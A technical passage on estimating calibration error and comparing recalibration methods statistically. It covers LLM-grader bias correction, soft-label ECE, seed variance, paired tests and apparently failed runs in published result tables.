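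$$\hat m_b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in b}(\hat y_i-p_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in b}(\hat y_j-y_j),$$

where $\hat y$ is the grader's label, $y$ the human label and $p$ the stated confidence. The first sum covers all graded answers in the bin, and the second only those with human labels. Averaged over samples, this gives the right moment even if the grader's errors depend on length, wording or confidence.

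However, the second sum is noisy when $m$ is small. The table shows the average ten-bin ECE when the graders make random mistakes and the model is calibrated, with evenly spread confidences and a true ECE of zero.

| Labels | Grader wrong on 10% | Grader wrong on 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 grader labels, uncorrected | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 200 human labels alone | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Both, combined as above | 0.056 | 0.025 |

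With only 200 human labels, the correction gives a higher average than the uncorrected grader in both columns. The correction is still useful because its error is sampling noise, unlike the uncorrected grader's bias. More human labels would reduce this noise, and a resampling test could account for it.

A grader also has to be quite accurate to add much to the human labels. If the model is calibrated, human labels of its answers at confidence $z$ have variance $z(1-z)$, while the variance of the correction is roughly the grader's error rate. At a confidence of 0.9, a grader that is wrong more than about 9% of the time therefore makes the estimate noisier than human labels alone would. *The RAT* (2026) found a similar limit in a different task, where a language-model grader with many false positives added little to 200 human annotations.

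The scale of the grader's scores also affects the error. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) estimated how often people preferred one model's answers to another's. With 100 human labels, the mean squared error was 0.0014 using those labels alone and 0.495 when the method also used the grader's raw scores. Rescaling the scores linearly reduced the error to 0.0014, about the same as with human labels alone.

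If a correction for the grader's errors is estimated on answers other than the ones being evaluated, more human labels won't remove the resulting bias. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing one correction between models can reverse their ranking, and gives a real example from a test of general knowledge. Sharing a correction can also distort calibration estimates. Suppose two models are both right 70% of the time and always state 70% confidence. The grader accepts 10% of wrong answers from either model, but it accepts 90% of the first model's correct answers and only 80% of the second's. If an evaluator corrects both with the average rate of 85%, the first model seems to be right 75% of the time and the second 65%. Both then have an apparent ECE of about 0.05 instead of 0, with the first model appearing underconfident and the second overconfident.

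The human labels can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that the grader's estimated error rates then describe its agreement with the annotator rather than with the truth. An evaluator who knows the annotators' error rates can correct for them, but only if the annotators and the grader err independently. That assumption fails when a wrong answer sounds plausible enough to fool both.

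### When the labels are probabilities

A grader can give the probability that an answer is right, rather than a yes or no. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) argues for keeping these probabilities when a small human-labelled set anchors the analysis, because rounding them to a single label discards useful information.

Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, adapts ECE to these labels. If case $i$ has a probability $q_i$ as its label, the share of positives in each bin becomes the average label $\bar q_b$:

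$$\mathrm{SMECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar q_b-\bar p_b\bigr|.$$

When the labels are 0 or 1, SMECE is ordinary ECE. If every prediction equals its label, SMECE is zero at any sample size, because there are no random outcomes to add noise.

In Leznik's main simulation, a predictor that outputs the true probabilities has an SMECE of zero but an ECE of 0.115, whether there are 500 cases or 10,000. An overconfident predictor has an ECE of only 0.039. Leznik concludes that ECE is structurally wrong for probabilistic labels, but the 0.115 arises because the simulation makes yes-or-no labels by rounding every probability above one half to 1 and the rest to 0. A case with a 60% chance of being positive is therefore always labeled positive.

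If the simulation drew each outcome at random with its true probability, the correct predictor's ECE would average about 0.010 with 5,000 cases and shrink towards zero with more cases. Leznik acknowledges this limitation, but also argues that ECE would penalise a correct prediction of 0.51 by about 0.5, because the outcome is always 0 or 1. This is wrong because ECE averages the outcomes in a bin before taking the absolute value. The simulation is a good argument against rounding probabilities, but not against using ECE with real outcomes.

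SMECE measures agreement with the labels, so it depends on how good they are. If a grader's probabilities in this simulation were as extreme as the overconfident predictor's, that predictor would have an SMECE of zero, although its true ECE is 0.077. The correct predictor would have an SMECE of 0.077 and look underconfident.

In general, SMECE can differ from the true binned error by at most

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar q_b-r_b\bigr|,$$

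where $r_b$ is the true frequency of the event among the cases in bin $b$. The labels therefore need to be right on average within each of the *predictor's* bins. Errors on individual cases do no harm if they cancel there, but calibration of the labels by their own values isn't enough. If half of all answers are right, a grader that gives every answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Measured against its labels, a calibrated predictor with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 would have an SMECE of 0.4.

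Graders can be far from calibrated. In *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference*, one grader's scores had a mean squared error of 0.468 against human labels, while always answering 0.5 would give 0.25 on yes-or-no labels. Platt scaling on 100 human labels lowered the grader's error to 0.202. An evaluator can also use the grader's probabilities in the corrected moment instead of its yes-or-no labels. The human labels then remove the grader's bias in each bin, even if its probabilities are miscalibrated.

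## Comparing calibration errors across random seeds

Futami and Ishida report each calibration error as a mean and standard deviation, over ten seeds for tabular data and five for images and text. They bold the lowest mean among competing corrections, regardless of the standard deviations. In one comparison, they trained a decision tree on clean ACSIncome labels and corrected it with PU data. Its maxECE, measured with weak labels, averaged 0.153 (standard deviation 0.029) after their multicalibration algorithm and 0.177 (0.045) after Platt scaling, so the algorithm's result is in bold. Whether the algorithm is really better here depends partly on what varied between runs.

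### What a new seed changes

Futami and Ishida create the test split first, with seed 42, and use it in every run. Each run's own seed then determines which cases from the other 80% of the data form the validation set, and it controls the random parts of training. They use the remaining cases for training and correction. On average, any two runs share three quarters of those remaining cases.

Weak labels add another source of randomness. The researchers generate the PU data inside each split by drawing with replacement, once from the positives and once from all cases. Their protocol implies new draws for every seed, and a result on CreditDefault supports this. Naive Bayes trained on PU data had an oracle ECE of 0.2812 and an oracle maxECE of 0.3141 there, both with a standard deviation of zero. These values fit a predictor that scores everyone 0.5, because 21.88% of the test cases default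 and 0.5 − 0.2188 = 0.2812. Such a predictor is the same in every run, yet its weak maxECE averaged 0.345 with a standard deviation of 0.068. Only new draws of the weak test data could have caused that spread.

The oracle standard deviation measures how much retraining changes the result on one fixed set of people. The weak standard deviation also includes the noise from redrawing weak data from those people, so a larger value doesn't mean that the correction itself is less stable.

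### Errors that every run shares

Neither standard deviation includes variation from the choice of test cases. Across different samples of 6,000 cardholders, the share of defaulters would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.005, and so would the constant predictor's ECE. The table shows a spread of zero because every run used the same cardholders. Hanada and Futami's CIFAR-10N results include a spread of zero for the same reason.

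Either the variation between training runs or the sampling error of the test set can be larger. In Khan and Misri's experiments, the accuracies of four models trained on all the data had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, while the sampling error of one run on the 1,065 test messages was 1.0 point. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports the opposite for a language model retrained with only the seed changed. Its test of 1,000 items implied a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

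Averaging over more seeds reduces only the part of the error that differs between runs. Imagine repeating the whole experiment many times with new data. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a single run's result across these repetitions, and $r$ the correlation between two runs in the same experiment. The mean of $S$ runs then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{S}\right).$$

The second term shrinks as $S$ grows, but the first doesn't. The spread within one experiment can't be used to estimate the first term, because it estimates only $\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$. With $r=0.5$ and ten seeds, the usual standard error would be about $0.22\sigma$, while the true one is $0.74\sigma$ and would only fall to $0.71\sigma$ with unlimited seeds.

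Sharing a pretrained model can create this kind of dependence. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) analyzed 125 runs of BERT, a language model, in which both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed varied. On two of three tasks, the results of two fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model had a correlation of 0.38. By the formula above, ten fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model are equivalent to only about 2.3 independent runs. The study concludes that each run should repeat every random stage that the compared methods repeat. A comparison that reuses one pretrained model tests the methods only from that starting point. This limitation applies to Futami and Ishida's main image and text experiments, which fine-tune pretrained models, presumably from the same starting weights each time.

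Running more seeds makes the mean more precise but doesn't remove a bias that all runs share. For the decision tree corrected with the multicalibration algorithm, the weak maxECE averaged 0.153, while the oracle maxECE averaged only 0.074. The gap is almost nine times the standard error of the weak mean. Much of it probably comes from small subgroups, whose noise raises maxECE in every run.

### Is 0.153 better than 0.177?

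The standard deviation describes how much single runs vary. The uncertainty of a mean over $S$ independent runs is the *standard error*, which is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt S$. Treating the two methods' runs as independent, we get

$$t=\frac{0.1766-0.1534}{\sqrt{(0.0288^2+0.0452^2)/10}}\approx 1.4.$$

If the methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise about 19% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.013 to 0.059. The result therefore shows neither that the algorithm is better nor that the methods are equally good. Showing that they are equally good would require the whole interval to lie within a margin chosen in advance.

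*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), a study of tools for finding features inside neural networks, turns this test into a minimum difference. With $S$ seeds per method and a standard deviation $s$ for single runs, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds

$$t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\;s\,\sqrt{2/S},$$

where the first factor comes from the $t$ distribution and is about 2.1 for ten seeds. Here $s$ is about 0.038, so the difference would have to exceed 0.036. With one run per method and the same $s$, it would have to exceed about 0.11.

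But the runs are not independent. In each seed, both methods correct the same tree, and they probably share the same weak test data. If an unlucky draw makes a small subgroup look badly calibrated, it is likely to raise both results. We should therefore subtract one method's result from the other's within each seed and analyze the ten differences. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the methods across seeds, those differences have variance

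$$s_1^2+s_2^2-2\rho s_1s_2.$$

| Correlation between methods | Standard deviation of differences | $t$ | p-value | Seeds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.065 | 1.1 | 0.29 | 63 |
| 0 | 0.054 | 1.4 | 0.20 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 1.9 | 0.10 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 0.023 | 3.2 | 0.01 | 10 |

The last column gives the approximate number of seeds needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.023. With ten seeds, the observed difference becomes significant once the correlation exceeds about 0.7. Readers can't tell from the published table whether it does, because two separate standard deviations don't measure how the results varied together. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) likewise reports that in economic simulations, pairing helps when outcomes within a seed are positively correlated and is equivalent to independent evaluation when the correlation is zero.

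The difference looks clearer in the oracle columns, where maxECE was 0.074 for the algorithm and 0.085 for Platt scaling, and the same unpaired test gives a $t$ of about 3.1. However, we can conclude from this only that the ranking would probably hold for new seeds with the same test people. If the worst subgroup is the smallest, with about 259 people, the choice of those people alone could give a single ECE a standard deviation of about 0.016, more than the difference of 0.011. Some of that error cancels because both methods are tested on the same people, but the table doesn't show how much.

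Many researchers compare the difference with the standard deviation instead of calculating a standard error. Tao and colleagues report that their methods differ from temperature scaling by 2 to 10 standard deviations over five seeds. Even two standard deviations would give an unpaired $t$ of about 3.2. On two of their datasets, each seed splits the data into new recalibration and test halves, so any two test sets share about half their cases. On the other two, the split stays fixed and each seed generates new simulated annotations. The standard deviation therefore reflects some test-sampling error on the first two datasets and none on the others.

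The standard deviation is a rough estimate when there are few runs. If results are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed one with ten runs, 0.6 to 3.7 times with four, and 0.4 to 32 times with two. This may be why the accuracy of Khan and Misri's four models had a spread of only 0.1 points, even though any two of them disagreed on 9.5% of the test messages. If most disagreements change whether the answer is right, and do so independently, accuracy should vary by about 0.6 points between seeds.

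Using another model's standard deviation is risky too. *MVC-Bench* (2026) measured how much ECE varied across three seeds, with fixed data splits, for several medical models that process images and text. The largest standard deviation it reports was about ten times the smallest.

### Failed runs

A mean can hide failed runs. When Futami and Ishida applied temperature scaling with clean labels to a support vector machine on ACSIncome, its mean accuracy fell from 78.09% to 66.88%, and the standard deviation rose from 0.19 to 23.67 points. Temperature scaling shouldn't change any predicted class, so these changes suggest that some runs failed.

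The numbers fit eight normal runs with an accuracy of 78.09% and two failed runs with 21.91%, which would give a mean of 66.85% and a standard deviation of 23.69 points. Since 21.91 is 100 − 78.09, the two failed runs may have reversed every prediction. A negative temperature would do that, although the method's definition requires a positive one.

This is an inference, because the table doesn't report individual runs, but a second result fits the same explanation. For a random forest on CreditDefault, accuracy fell from 81.81% to an average of 75.45%, with a standard deviation of 20.11 points. One reversed run in ten would give an average of 75.45% and a standard deviation of 20.12 points.

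Such a failure can change which method looks best. In the same random forest experiment, temperature scaling had an average maxECE of 0.104 and Platt scaling 0.088. If one temperature scaling run failed and the other nine were close together, those nine averaged about 0.075 and the failed one was about 0.37. Temperature scaling would then have beaten Platt scaling's average in a typical run but failed seriously in one run out of ten, and the mean of 0.104 would describe neither outcome well. A developer who checks accuracy after recalibration would catch the failure and might choose temperature scaling, while an automated system that recalibrates without checks might be safer with Platt scaling.

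The text experiment may contain another failure. Before correction, the classifier trained on clean labels had an average maxECE of 0.098 over five seeds, with a standard deviation that was also 0.098. Four runs near 0.054 and one near 0.27 would produce these numbers. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the reversed accuracies, which also had to match the accuracy before recalibration, because we can always find two values that match a mean and a standard deviation. Whether or not a run failed, the usual 95% interval for this mean would run from −0.02 to 0.22. The normal approximation is poor here because a calibration error can't be negative.

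### A thousand lowest means

Futami and Ishida's results on tabular data fill 24 tables, each with seven groups of competing methods and six columns of calibration errors. That makes about a thousand comparisons, and some method will have the lowest mean in each even if all the methods are equally good. For the random forest on ACSIncome with clean labels, the multicalibration algorithm left maxECE at 0.0539. The uncorrected predictor is in bold in the oracle column and the "corrected" one in the weak column, although both columns use the same formula when the labels are clean.

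Testing each difference would be better, but some tests would be significant by chance. *Holm's correction* deals with this by using stricter thresholds. With $m$ comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails.

Having few seeds limits how many comparisons can reach statistical significance. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), a study of language-model agents, compares methods with an exact test on the paired differences. If two methods are equally good and the differences are symmetric around zero, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore computes the total under every combination of signs, and the p-value is the fraction of these totals at least as far from zero as the observed one. With $S$ seeds there are $2^S$ combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value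 is $2/2^S$.

With eight seeds, the study's smallest possible p-value is 0.0078, just below the first Holm threshold of 0.0083 for its six main comparisons. Ten seeds would allow at most 25 comparisons, and a thousand comparisons would need at least 16 seeds. With five seeds, as in Futami and Ishida's image and text experiments, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so even a single comparison can't reach significance at the 5% level with this test.

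*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models with random rewards, applies Holm's correction within seven families of 10 to 150 tests. It also averages results from different stages of training within each seed before comparing seeds, because repeated measurements of one run are not independent. Hanada and Futami similarly reduce each dataset's 720 combinations of predictor, seed, number of annotators and type of noise to ten seed averages, then calculate the standard deviation from those. Futami and Ishida instead count improvements among up to 720 pooled runs. Those runs come from only four test sets, so the count is much less informative than one from 720 independent trials.

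Choosing a method by its test result creates a further bias. For images and text, Futami and Ishida's summary figure shows whichever of three corrections had the lowest average test error on the measure shown. If three methods are equally good and their means have independent errors, the lowest mean is on average 0.85 standard errors below the true value. The errors are probably correlated here, which reduces the bias. Futami and Ishida call the figure a descriptive comparison and distinguish it from selection on validation data. For tabular data, they select the correction on validation data and measure it on the test set, but the plotted comparison uses clean validation labels, which a user with only weak labels wouldn't have.

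### A sound procedure

A fair comparison of two recalibration methods could follow these steps:

1. Before any test results are available, choose the main measure, the bins, the subgroups and their minimum size, and the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
2. Run both methods with the same seeds, data splits and weak labels. Repeat every random stage that would vary in actual use.
3. Choose settings, and the method itself if necessary, on validation data.
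4. Publish the result of every run, including failures, so that readers can calculate paired differences themselves.
5. Report the average paired difference with a confidence interval, and correct for the number of comparisons.
6. Resample the test cases to measure the error that all seeds share.

*Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) follows several of these steps. It compares ways of deciding when a language model should spend more computation on a problem. It uses four seeds and one fixed set of problems, refits and recalibrates every method within each seed, and reports paired intervals and the individual differences. On those problems, the proposed method used less computation in every seed, while the differences in overall usefulness were positive in some seeds and negative in others, with intervals that included zero.

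To compare two methods across seeds, a bootstrap should use the same resampled test set for both methods and all seeds, then average the difference between the methods over the seeds. For maxECE, it should search the whole list of subgroups again in each resample, because the worst subgroup may change. Bootstrapping adds noise to each ECE, but some of this noise cancels in the difference if the methods are similarly calibrated.

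*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap of this kind to compare two ways of measuring a language model's confidence. The interval for the difference in ECE excluded zero for 11 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The other four came from a benchmark with only 466 shared questions, where the differences had the same sign but the intervals were too wide to exclude zero.

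Resampling the seeds as well covers both sources of error. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) did this for methods that shrink language models. In five of eight comparisons, which method was better depended on the seed. In three of those five, the ranking by the five-seed average still held in more than 95% of the resamples. A single run could therefore have given the wrong ranking even where the average was fairly stable, although according to the paper, five seeds give only a rough picture of the variation between runs.

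With even fewer seeds, the bootstrap can be badly overconfident. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a paired bootstrap protocol for experiments with about three seeds. If all three differences are positive, every resample has a positive average, so the interval excludes zero. Yet when two methods are equally good, all three differences have the same sign a quarter of the time. A sign test would give a p-value of 0.25, which better reflects how weak the evidence is.

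Splitting the error into its sources also shows what to collect next. If paired differences vary a lot between seeds, more training runs will help. If they vary mainly with the weak labels, redrawing the weak data several times for each trained model is more efficient than training more models. If most of the error comes from the test cases, as it may for a subgroup of 45 people, the comparison needs more people from that subgroup.
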